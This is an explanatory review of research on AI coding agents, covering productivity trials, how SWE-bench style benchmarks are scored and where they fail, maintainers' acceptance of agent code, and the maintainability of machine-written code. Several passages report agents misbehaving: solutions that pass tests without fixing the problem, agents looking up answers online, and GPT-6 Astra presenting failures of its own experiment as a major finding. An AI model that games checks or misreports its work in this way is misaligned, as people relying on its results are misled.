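Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, compared 669 developers, before and after they adopted agents, with 228 who worked where nobody used agents. The adopters' pull request descriptions became 76.8 per cent longer and their testing improved slightly, while their coding effort stayed about the same. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that gains in coding did not lead to equally large gains in finished software.

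### Which work, and which engineers

To make the trials easier to compare, the last column below converts time savings into tasks per hour. For trials that counted tasks or pull requests, the figures assume that working hours and task size stayed the same.

| Study | Work | Reported result | Tasks per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | One small new program | 55.8% less time | +126% |
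| Paradis and colleagues | A task set by researchers | 21% less time | +27% |
| Cui and colleagues | Ordinary work at three companies | 26% more tasks | +26% |
| METR, early 2025 | Developers' own mature projects | 19% more time | −16% |
| METR, late 2025, returning developers | Their own projects | 18% less time | +22% |
| METR, late 2025, new developers | Their own projects, some small or new | 4% less time | +4% |
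| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Ordinary work at Microsoft | 24% more pull requests | +24% |

The oldest tool in the table produced by far the largest gain, so the gain probably reflects the task rather than a better model. The task was to write a short, self-contained program with visible tests, which required no knowledge of existing code and was quick to check. Wittig and colleagues also found that studies tended to report smaller benefits for more complex tasks. Four of the other results lie between 22 and 27 per cent, but this agreement may be a coincidence because they measure different things under different conditions.

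Less experienced engineers usually gain more from AI, according to Cui and colleagues and most of the studies in the review that examined the question. Results for senior engineers conflict. Some studies found smaller gains or no significant effect, and one found that their productivity fell, but another found that only experienced developers benefited. At Microsoft, junior engineers and senior managers both gained more than mid-level engineers. Engineers in their first year there had an especially large gain, although some of it may have come from learning the job.

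Familiarity with the code differs from experience. An engineer with twenty years of experience knows nothing about a new employer's software when she starts, so an agent that can find the right file in seconds may help her a great deal. After five years there, she knows where the file is and may gain less from the agent. This would explain why the maintainers in METR's 2025 trial took longer with AI, most of all on the issues they knew best.

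The Microsoft data fit that explanation less well, because engineers with more than 15 years at the company gained more than those with five to 15. But long service doesn't guarantee familiarity with a particular codebase, since people change teams. METR's 2025 participants were both experienced and familiar with their code, so that trial can't separate the effects of experience and familiarity either. Researchers could separate them by giving the same engineers tasks in familiar and unfamiliar code, and randomizing the use of AI in both.

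## Repository work, from passing tests to being merged, 2023 to 2026

The slowdown in METR's 2025 trial was surprising partly because the best agents at the time could already complete 40 to 52 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified on their own, and those tasks also come from real open-source projects. METR later found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the benchmark's tests, which makes the two results easier to reconcile.

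### How a bug report becomes a scored task

Carlos Jimenez and colleagues introduced SWE-bench in 2023. They took its tasks from the history of twelve open-source Python projects, looking for pull requests that had fixed a reported problem and had also added or changed tests. Suppose an engineer has fixed the shop's tax error after a customer reported it, and has added a test for it. The benchmark would turn this into a task as follows:

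1. Software restores the code to its state just before the fix.
2. It runs the engineer's tests on the old code and on the corrected code. The task is usable only if at least one test fails on the old code and passes on the corrected code.
3. The agent receives the old code and the text of the report, without the engineer's fix or the new tests.
4. When the agent has finished, the software runs the hidden tests on its version. The agent succeeds if the failing tests now pass and the tests that passed before still do.

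This gives researchers many realistic tasks that a computer can score in minutes. But the engineer wrote the tests to check one particular fix and probably discussed it with colleagues first, whereas an agent has only the report.

In the original SWE-bench experiments, the best model solved about 2 per cent of the tasks. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people had screened for unfair tests, followed in 2024. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had a reported score of 95.0 per cent, according to Digital Applied (2026). Scores also rose quickly on harder successors. On SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks, the best score went from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months.

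| Benchmark | Date | Leading score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, full set | Late 2023 | About 2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Early 2025 | 40–52% |
| SWE-bench Verified | June 2026 | 95.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 2026 | 80.3% |
| Kotlin Benchmark | November 2026 | 75.3% |

The rows use different tasks, so their scores don't show a single trend. Many of the scores also come from the companies that sell the models. Digital Applied found that 99 of the 100 entries on one SWE-bench Verified leaderboard were self-reported. On SWE-Bench Pro, it found a 17.3-point gap between a vendor's own score and the score from a standardised test, and a 5.2-point spread among three agents using the same model.

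Current agents differ far more in price than in success rate. On the Kotlin Benchmark, which covers the Kotlin programming language, Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 68.0 per cent of tasks at an average of 22 cents each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 70.7 per cent at $3.13 each, 14 times as much.

### Faulty tests and task descriptions

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro after finding that SWE-bench Verified no longer gave a useful signal, partly because models had seen its tasks in training. It then examined the replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks are broken. The faults fall into four groups, and some of them lower scores while others raise them:

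| Fault | What it might look like in the shop | Likely effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests require the same function name that the engineer happened to choose | Too low |
| Underspecified task | The tests require rounding up to the next cent, but the report never mentions rounding | Too low |
| Tests that cover too little | The tests try one discounted item, so a fix that fails for a full basket passes | Too high |
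| Misleading task | The report asks for tax on the full price, but the tests expect tax on the reduced price | Too low |

An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks based on the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. OpenAI then had these reviewed in two ways. In the first, investigating agents ran tests and read the code, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 tasks were broken. In the second, five experienced engineers looked at each flagged task, which gave a count of 249. Neither review covered the tasks the filter let through, so the true number could be higher.

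Fable 5's top score of 80.3 per cent is itself evidence of a problem, because an agent that failed every broken task could reach only about 70 per cent (the model's name comes from LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*). Fable 5 failed about 144 tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 that OpenAI classed as broken in its smaller count. Weak tests can't explain all of these passes, because OpenAI attributed only about 30 of the 200 to weak tests. On the rest, the model presumably guessed an unstated requirement or had seen the original fix during training.

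OpenAI had a commercial reason to find fault with the benchmark, since LeoDex puts the OpenAI model it compared 21 points behind Fable 5. But the audit embarrassed OpenAI, which had to withdraw its recommendation, and the engineers' review was harsher than the one by OpenAI's agents and researchers. The finding makes it hard to rank two models that are five points apart on SWE-Bench Pro. It casts little doubt on the overall rise in scores, because the benchmark already contained the faulty tasks when the best score was 23.3 per cent.

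### What maintainers would merge

Maintainers may not want a solution even if it passes good tests. To measure the difference between passing tests and satisfying maintainers, METR recruited four active maintainers for a study it published in March 2026. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified.

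METR took solutions that five language models had already written for these issues: four versions of Claude, from 3.5 Sonnet to 4.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI's GPT-5. It submitted each one as a pull request in a private copy of the project, restored to its state at the time. The maintainers reviewed 296 of these, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. They either accepted each change or asked for more work, and gave their main reason. They knew some of the changes came from people, but METR did not tell them which.

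The human changes were 47 of the original fixes, all of which the projects had merged at the time. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of them. They found most of the rest close to acceptable, and rated the average human fix 90 per cent of the way to being mergeable. Some reviewers will accept a clumsy variable name that others would send back.

METR corrected for this inconsistency by dividing each model's acceptance rate by the human rate:

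$$\text{adjusted rate} = \frac{\text{share of issues with an accepted solution}}{0.68}$$

If the maintainers accepted a model's solutions on 34 per cent of issues, its adjusted rate is therefore 50 per cent. On average, the five models produced solutions that passed the tests on about 56 per cent of issues, and solutions that the maintainers would merge on about 21 per cent. The adjustment raises the merge rate to about 31 per cent, leaving a gap that METR puts at exactly 24.2 percentage points.

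The correction depends on just 47 human fixes, and METR's margins of error don't include the uncertainty from such a small sample. The true human rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 55 and 81 per cent. The gap would then be between 18 and 30 points, which is still large.

#### Why they said no

The maintainers could give three main reasons for rejecting a change. Some changes were poor code, for instance because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something elsewhere in the program. The most serious failures were changes that did not properly fix the reported problem, although they had passed the tests meant to detect it.

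Later Claude models tended to fail in milder ways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced many more acceptable solutions than 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests without fixing the problem. Claude 4 Opus produced only slightly more acceptable solutions than 3.7 Sonnet, but it solved many issues on which 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, though in code the maintainers disliked. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality. GPT-5 was clearly weaker than the Claude models in this respect.

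The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. A single maintainer judged all the pytest changes, so it is unclear whether the larger gap there reflects the project's strictness or that maintainer's.

#### A first draft against a finished change

The agents had one attempt and never saw the reviewer's comments, while the human fixes were the final merged versions, which developers could usually revise after feedback. METR therefore warns against treating the result as a direct comparison of people and agents, or as proof of a lasting limit on what agents can do. It expects better instructions to prevent many of the style complaints.

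Other conditions helped the agents. METR deleted debugging files the agents had left behind and told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, though a real project might have required them. The maintainers couldn't run the usual automatic checks, but METR told them that the changes had passed tests. It is unclear whether all these conditions helped or hurt the agents overall.

The study is best read as a measure of how often an agent's first draft is good enough. Employers also need to know how long revisions take. An agent might correct a naming mistake in two minutes but get a misunderstood tax rule wrong again, and the reviewer has to read every version. METR suggests timing people and agents until the change is finished, which would measure this.

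Maintainers' acceptance matters more as tasks get longer. METR also estimated the length of task, in human working time, that each model completes successfully half the time. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, this was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests, but about eight minutes when it meant being accepted by the maintainers. The exact lengths are uncertain because most of the benchmark's tasks are short, with the average human fix changing only about 17 lines.

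All five models date from mid-2024 to autumn 2025, so they are old by now. Acceptance rose over that period, apparently by about 10 points a year less than test scores, but the difference largely disappears when the analysis includes only models that were the best available at the time.

### Newer models and written standards

In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) applied maintainers' standards to models from the first half of 2026. They work at Cognition, which makes its own coding agent. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote down in advance what would stop them from merging a solution, instead of reading every one. Each of the 150 tasks took more than 40 hours to prepare.

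A solution with any blocking fault scores zero. Solutions without one earn points for qualities such as readability. One check runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there cannot detect the bug. Another measures whether the agent changed files it had no reason to touch.

Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in June 2026, scored 13.4 per cent on the 50 hardest tasks, but that score depends as much on the choice of tasks as on the model. It scored 34.3 per cent on the hardest 100 and 51.8 per cent on all 150. If it used the same settings throughout, it must have scored about 55 per cent on the middle 50 and 87 per cent on the easiest 50.

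In one seemingly trivial task, a program prints warnings from many places, and the agent has to send them all through a single new function. For warnings several lines long, Opus 4.8 repeatedly sent the first line through the function and printed the others directly. The user sees the same text, but if somebody later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of each multi-line warning will be saved there. The maintainer had made this a blocking fault, so the solution scored zero.

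FrontierCode's tasks and models are newer than those in METR's study, but it is weaker evidence of what maintainers would do, because language models judge the criteria that tests can't check, such as whether code follows a project's conventions. Its scores are also out of date. *FrontierCode 1.1*, a page by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a revision that scores a run zero if the agent looked up the solution online, and Cognition has since moved to version 2.0.

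Senior SWE-Bench, from the company Snorkel AI, separates working solutions from well-made ones. Its "tasteful" solutions must also satisfy a judge of the code's taste and meet the design preferences set for each task. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, gives both rates for four models:

| Model | Working solution | Tasteful solution | Tasteful as a share of working |
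|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% | 28% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% | 44% |

GPT-5.5 is first on one measure and last on the other. A firm would choose it for a throwaway script but not for code it has to maintain for ten years. The results agree with METR's finding that an earlier OpenAI model was weaker on code quality, though taste is partly subjective, and a different judge might have rated GPT-5.5 higher.

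Three weeks later, Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied for first place with 33 tasteful solutions each (Snorkel AI, 2026). All three models succeeded on only 13 tasks, but at least one succeeded on 55. A team that could recognise the best of three solutions would therefore get many more tasteful solutions from using all three models than from using any one, but it would have three solutions to review for every task.

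### Pull requests on GitHub, by kind of task

Maintainers have also judged agents' pull requests in the ordinary course of their work. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering 3.0*, collected 456,000 pull requests by five coding agents from GitHub. Projects accepted these less often than pull requests by people.

In *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, Pinna and colleagues (2026) analysed 7,156 pull requests from this collection and found that acceptance rates varied considerably by kind of task. Projects accepted 82.1 per cent of documentation changes but 66.1 per cent of new features. Claude Code had the highest acceptance rates for documentation (92.3 per cent) and new features (72.6 per cent), and Cursor had the highest for bug fixes (80.4 per cent).

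In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe and colleagues (2025) examined 567 pull requests written with Claude Code, often for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), documentation or tests. Projects merged 83.8 per cent of them, compared with 91.0 per cent of human pull requests. A little over half of the merged Claude Code pull requests were merged without further changes.

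These rates are far above those in METR's study, and how the pull requests were produced explains much of the difference. A person chose which tasks to give the agent, could discard a bad result before anyone else saw it, and could ask for changes after a review. That person may even have been the maintainer.

The same freedom makes it risky to compare agents, or agents with people, by their overall acceptance rates. Suppose two agents are equally good, with 82.1 per cent of their documentation changes accepted and 66.1 per cent of their new features. If one gets 80 documentation tasks and 20 features, and the other gets 20 and 80, their overall rates will be 78.9 and 69.3 per cent. The gap of almost ten points comes entirely from the mix of tasks. Comparing them separately on each kind of task removes this gap, but tasks of the same kind can still differ in difficulty. A "bug fix" can be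 correcting a misspelt label or repairing a fault that three engineers have failed to fix. If people keep the harder bugs for themselves, agents will look better than they are.

### Rebuilding a program that already exists

Agents have done some of their most impressive work on tasks where an existing program already produces the desired result, so nobody needs to describe it. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* presents a benchmark of such tasks, developed with METR, in which an agent must rebuild one of 25 programs without seeing its source code.

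The agent gets the documentation, some example tests and a copy of the original program, but no internet access. It can run the original as often as it likes, for example to see what it does with an empty file. It then has to plan and write a complete program of its own. For scoring, software copies the new program to a sealed-off environment that doesn't contain the original and runs the tests there. The task counts as solved only if the new program's output exactly matches the original's on every test. About a third of the tests are hidden, which prevents an agent from simply storing the expected answers.

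Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. The rebuild failed under the strict rule because even the best versions failed one of the 2,001 tests, which covered a rare case involving dates. Epoch AI reasonably treats this as a near-perfect copy.

It estimates that an engineer without AI would have needed between two and 17 weeks. This is a judgement, because nobody timed an engineer on the task. Two weeks at $50 an hour would cost $4,000, and the agent would still be cheaper if an engineer needed only a tenth of that time. *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026), which announced the preliminary results in April, offered them as evidence that AI could already do some coding tasks that take people weeks.

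In the first full results, every model could rebuild the small programs, but none could completely rebuild a large one, even in a run that lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Opus 4.7 solved 56 per cent of tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 44 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 32 per cent, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Failed attempts typically passed at least 90 per cent of the tests.

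The original programs are open source, so the models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI checked for signs of memorisation and found that agents had rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on others that did. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the agents succeeded, although it may have helped.

Translating a program into another language is a closely related task. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest score in Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026) in October, with 69.8 per cent at about $76 a test. GPT-6.1 Sol scored within five points of that at $6.51 a test.

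Hobbyists have found the same advantage in old video games. Games are usually sold only as machine instructions, and teams of volunteers used to spend years recovering readable source code. The recovered code can be checked by translating it back into machine instructions and comparing the result with the original, so an agent can keep correcting a function until the two match. By October 2026, 404 Media reported, agents had made recovery so much faster that decomp.dev, a site where volunteers coordinated such projects, announced it was closing. Its operators said AI had broken the social side of the hobby.

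In all these cases, the original program defines what the new one should do. As with EvoSuite's generated tests, the original's current behavior counts as correct, so a perfect copy of the shop's website would keep the tax error. The method suits a firm that wants to move a reliable old program to a new language, but an agent can't use it to work out how a new feature should behave.

### One organisation's own work

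Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes how one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried in February 2026 to automate three of his regular tasks using AI agents. The agents failed all three. One task was to rebuild an interactive web page for an economic model with more than 40 adjustable settings. The page looked excellent, but its mathematics was wrong, according to gu-log's *An Epoch AI Researcher Tested It* (2026).

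Hong, Burnham and Bye extended this to a larger set of tasks in *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026). They scored each result by hand against the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent.

A result that meets two thirds of the requirements still needs repair, and the missing third may include the hardest part. In one task, GPT-6 Astra planned and ran a small experiment on language models. It set their response length limit so low that 22 per cent of runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as a major finding about the models. No error message appeared, so only a person who understood the experiment's purpose would have caught the mistake.

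A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including that month's leaders. None met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points behind Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models tended to stick with their first attempt and preferred their own output to better work by people. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

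Only some of this work resembles software engineering. Data analysis, building the interactive page and running the experiment all require writing code that gives correct results. Designing a graphic and choosing a research question are much less similar, and they help pull the averages down because agents did better at clearly defined work, such as coding, than at open-ended work. Software engineers also do open-ended work, such as deciding what a new feature should do, so the weaker results are still relevant to them.

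Epoch's staff both set the standard and graded the results. They dropped a basic chart-making task from the collection because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. The claim that no model met the standard on any task therefore applies to a list from which Epoch had already removed a task that agents could do.

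Overall rankings have limited use in choosing a model for software work. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) puts GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Fable 5.1 on Epoch's general index but three points behind on the software index. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in November in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, using a benchmark that covers eleven fields, from chip design to law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but they judged it bad at software engineering.

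## Whether machine-written code can be changed later

Some maintainers in METR's study rejected working code because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Such faults matter partly because somebody will have to change the code later. Test results can't show whether that will be hard, and maintainers can only predict it.

### Working elsewhere and being easy to change

"Flexible" can describe two different properties of a program. The streetlight network was flexible in that it worked, unchanged, in a second neighbourhood. People also call a program flexible if they can easily change it when requirements change, which is closer to maintainability.

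Whether a program is easy to edit is separate from whether it works in a new neighbourhood. If the town wanted brighter lamps near a school, an engineer would have to retrain the network, because its behaviour was set by 14 numbers that nobody could interpret directly. Most of the human engineers' rules failed in the second neighbourhood, but they were written as a table, so she could find the relevant row and change it.

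Suppose the government exempts children's clothes from sales tax. In one version of a shop's website, every page uses a single function to calculate tax, so an engineer makes one edit. In another, an agent has copied the calculation into the basket, the receipt and the refund page. Both versions charged the right tax before the exemption and passed the same tests. But in the second, the engineer has to find and edit all three copies, and if she misses the one on the refund page, customers get the wrong refund.

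A study that ends when the first version is finished can count warning signs, such as duplicated lines, but it can't measure how much harder they make later changes. Measuring that requires a second stage, in which other people change the code and researchers record how difficult the changes are. The code should be assigned to those people at random.

### A trial with a second developer

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial with 151 participants, 95 per cent of them professional developers. It ran between October 2024 and January 2025 and used a small Java web application for finding recipes.

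1. Developers added a feature to the application. Those who preferred working with AI used it, most often GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT or Cursor, and the rest worked without it. This gave 39 AI-assisted solutions and 37 unassisted ones.
2. New developers each received one of these solutions at random, from a predecessor they did not know, and extended it without using AI. Forty completed the task on AI-assisted code and 35 on unassisted code.

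| Second-stage result | AI-assisted code | Unassisted code | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 min | 173 min | −37 (−90 to +38) |
| Average CodeHealth, from 1 to 10 | 8.49 | 8.44 | +0.05 (−0.03 to +0.12) |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% | 0 (−1 to +1 point) |
| Developers' rating of their own productivity, from 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 | −0.10 (−0.40 to +0.10) |

CodeHealth is a score that falls when code has features that make it hard to follow, such as deep nesting. CodeScene, the company that employs the study's first author, sells a tool based on the score.

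None of the differences was statistically significant. The 37-minute gap was small compared with the spread in individual times, which ran from under half an hour to 13 hours. If you picked one developer at random from each group, the one with AI-assisted code would have been faster only about 54 per cent of the time.

Borg and colleagues reported no systematic advantage or disadvantage for maintainability. That is a fair reading, but the trial could easily have missed a medium-sized effect. They had calculated that they needed 128 people in the second stage and got 75, which gave them a 57 per cent chance of detecting one. The interval for time is compatible with AI-assisted code taking 38 minutes longer to extend, more than a fifth of the median for unassisted code. Nearly half of all participants also took breaks, so many of the times are their own estimates.

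A second analysis adjusted for the first developer's Java skill and experience with AI. If that developer was a habitual AI user, using AI raised the final CodeHealth score slightly, by an estimated 0.10 points. Having an advanced Java programmer rather than a beginner as the first developer also raised it slightly, by 0.16 points.

The first stage was not randomised, so the trial's results may reflect differences between the two groups of people as well as the use of AI. The AI users included more Java beginners, which probably made their code worse, if it had any effect.

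The biggest limitation is scale. The application had about 2,500 lines of code, and some participants completed the second task with fewer than ten new lines. The AI tools of the time also did less by themselves than current agents. Even so, four AI users added more than 2,000 lines each, one of them 10,788, while nobody working without AI added more than 660. The two who added the most had the highest CodeHealth scores in the first stage, but CodeHealth is an average over files, so it doesn't fall just because there is more code to read. Borg and colleagues identify this kind of bloat as a risk for future research to examine.

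### Projects before and after adopting AI

Other researchers have followed whole projects for months. Comparing a project before and after it adopts a tool would be misleading, because most active projects grow anyway. The difference-in-differences method corrects for this by subtracting the change in similar projects that did not adopt the tool:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{adopters after} - \text{adopters before}) - (\text{others after} - \text{others before}).$$

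If a project's complexity score rises from 1,000 to 1,500 after it adopts an agent, while a similar project without one goes from 800 to 1,000, the effect is 500 − 200, or 300 points. Researchers often use the logarithms of the scores instead, which compares growth rates. The first project's score grew by 50 per cent and the second's by 25 per cent. Since 1.5/1.25 = 1.2, the first project's code is 20 per cent more complex than expected from the second's growth.

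The method assumes that, without the tool, adopters would have changed in the same way as non-adopters. Nobody can observe this directly, but researchers can check whether the two groups followed similar trends before adoption. If they did not, the estimate is less trustworthy.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 806 open-source projects that had added a Cursor configuration file and 1,380 similar projects that had not. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) used it to study agents that submit their own pull requests. It looked separately at 401 projects with no sign of an earlier AI editor and 117 that had already used one.

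Both studies counted warnings from static analysis tools, which flag likely problems in code without running it. They also used a complexity score that rises with branches, loops and nesting.

| Average effect after adoption | Cursor | Agents, no earlier AI editor | Agents, after an AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +3%* | +36% | +3%* |
| Lines of code added | +29% | +77% | −6%* |
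| Static-analysis warnings | +30% | +18% | +19%* |
| Code complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |

\* Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The projects that adopted Cursor added three to five times as many lines as expected in the first month, but the gain was gone after two months, while the extra warnings and complexity remained. Projects that went straight to autonomous agents kept more of their gain, adding roughly 50 to 110 per cent more lines than expected over the following six months. In projects that already had an AI editor when they adopted agents, the number of lines added rose only briefly, and by the sixth month it was about 61 per cent lower than expected. That last group had only 73 comparison projects, so its figures are the least certain.

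In their study of Cursor, He and colleagues found that projects with more warnings and complexity added less code afterwards. But they estimate that complexity would have to rise by about 300 per cent to cancel the gain from Cursor, and it rose by 42 per cent. They think the gain faded because many developers became frustrated with Cursor and used it less. This fits their finding that output stayed higher in months when developers were still editing the Cursor configuration.

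It is also unclear how much of the extra complexity came from the AI's style of coding, because much of it seems to have come from having more code. With project size and activity held constant, adopting Cursor raised complexity by about 9 per cent and had no clear effect on warnings. In the projects that moved from an AI editor to agents, complexity was already higher than expected two months before the first agent pull request, so the agents can't have caused that part of the increase. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

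A complexity score is still only a warning sign, since 42 per cent more complexity doesn't mean the next change takes 42 per cent longer. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) looked at what happened to code from five agents after popular projects merged it. The agents' pull requests needed no more follow-up work per line than human ones, and in several cases less. People may have given the agents easier tasks, though. The comparison is also per line, so an agent that uses twice as many lines for the same feature would create twice the follow-up work at the same rate per line.

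The agents also differed more from each other than they did as a group from people. The odds that a project would later undo a merged change ranged from half the baseline for the best agent to 1.31 times the baseline for the worst. A team that already uses agents could count how many of each agent's merged changes it later undid, from records it probably has.

### Agents extending their own code

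In real projects, people choose the agents' tasks and clean up some of the results. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, removed the people. Their benchmark has 36 problems, each divided into between three and eight stages, for a total of 196. In one problem, an agent builds a tool for searching source code:

1. The first version searches Python files for exact text and simple patterns.
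2. The tool must then handle JavaScript and C++ too.
3. It must find code by its structure, not just its text.
4. It must fix some of what it finds automatically.
5. Finally, it must support Go, Rust and Java.

At each stage, the agent gets the new requirements and its earlier code, but no record of its earlier reasoning. An agent that wrote Python-specific logic throughout the first version has to undo much of it at stages 2 and 5. The agent never sees the tests, and under the strict score a stage counts only if the program passes all the tests for that stage and every earlier one.

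No agent in the paper completed a whole problem, and the best, GPT-5.5, passed 14.8 per cent of stages. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page listed newer models in November 2026:

| Model and effort setting | Strict score | Core tests only | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
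| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 14.3% | 70.9% | 0.66 | 0.38 | $3.84 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 72.4% | 0.47 | 0.24 | $7.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 71.9% | 0.50 | 0.24 | $4.17 |

GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5.5 by three stages out of 196, which could be luck. Progress has been far slower here than on SWE-Bench Pro. But the strict score is harsh, because one early mistake counts against every later stage until the agent fixes it, and agents have to guess some of the unusual cases that the hidden tests cover. Most programs pass the core tests, which check only what the requirements state or show.

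Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated. Erosion measures how far a program's complexity has collected in a few large functions. Each function gets a weight,

$$\text{weight} = \text{complexity} \times \sqrt{\text{lines}},$$

where complexity counts the independent paths through the function. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. If a program has one function with complexity 20 and 100 lines, its weight is 200. Two more functions with complexity 5 and 25 lines weigh 25 each. Erosion is then 200/250, or 0.8.

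Agents tended to add the code for each new requirement to a function that was already large. Erosion rose in 77 per cent of runs and verbosity in 75.5 per cent. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, partly because the agent wrote the same pair of branches for each of seven options instead of one shared piece of code. The average cost of a stage more than doubled from the start of a problem to the end, while the share of programs passing the core tests fell from 64.6 to 35.5 per cent. Harder requirements in the later stages may explain some of that fall.

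Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 Python projects on GitHub. These had an average erosion of 0.34 and verbosity of 0.19, compared with 0.68 and 0.44 for the agents' programs. Erosion rose over time in 53 per cent of the projects. The comparison is uneven because no people attempted the 36 problems, and a stage of the benchmark may involve much more new work than a typical change to an established project. Machine-written code also isn't always wordier than human code. In the newer scores, GPT-6 Astra's verbosity of 0.16 is below the GitHub projects' average, although its erosion is still well above theirs.

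Telling GPT-5.5 which bad habits to avoid reduced the erosion in its code from 0.49 to 0.21, but also lowered its strict score from 14.8 to 9.2 per cent. With such instructions, most models' code started cleaner but then deteriorated at about the same rate as without them.

*SWE-Milestone* (2026) found a similar problem using tasks reconstructed from the histories of real projects. Agents scored above 80 per cent on isolated tasks but only 38 per cent when each task built on their earlier work. An employer who wants an agent to maintain a program for a year should therefore expect it to perform worse than it does on single bug fixes.

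### If machines do the maintenance

Most of these measures come from research on what people find hard to read. If agents will also do the maintenance, it may not matter much whether people can follow the code. A long function that is hard for an engineer to follow might cause an agent no trouble.

The best evidence for this view comes from *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026), which gave Claude Code 33 tasks on matched clean and messy versions of the same programs. The agent succeeded equally often on both, but on clean code it used 7 to 8 per cent fewer tokens (the fragments of text that model providers charge for) and reopened files about 34 per cent less often.

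Savings of that size would rarely pay for a clean-up. If an agent's typical task costs $3, clean code saves about 24 cents per task, so a $50 clean-up would take more than 200 later tasks to pay for itself.

Other studies suggest that tangled code can cause agents more serious trouble. Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026), in *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, asked language models to tidy 5,000 short Python programs without changing their behaviour, then ran each program's tests. The risk of breaking a program was 15 to 30 per cent lower when the original had a high CodeHealth score. Most of the models were medium-sized and from 2025, so the risk may be smaller with the best current agents. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 465 pull requests written by agents and found that CodeHealth was also associated with how many tokens other agents used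 to review and fix them. Keeping the pull requests small did not make up for poor code.

The most direct test is *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026), a two-stage study in which agents do both stages. It compared how later agents performed on code with a history of agent changes and on code that developers had written. It found that benchmarks that start from developers' code, as most do, overstate what agents can sustain on their own. This suggests that the state of the code affects how well agents perform. The matched-pairs study may have found no effect on success because it tested single tasks, while the damage from agents' changes can build up over many tasks.

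In mid-2026, agents could not reliably remove design faults from their own code. *SmellBench* (2026) planted design faults in clean code and asked agents to remove them. The best combination, Qwen Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 50.34 for removing faults. The agents concentrated on faults within one file and missed those that involved several, such as the tax calculation copied into three pages.

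Instead of maintaining code, a team could have an agent rewrite the program whenever it becomes tangled. This worked for the ISUCON runner-up, but the agents in Epoch AI's tests could not completely rebuild large programs, which need maintenance most.

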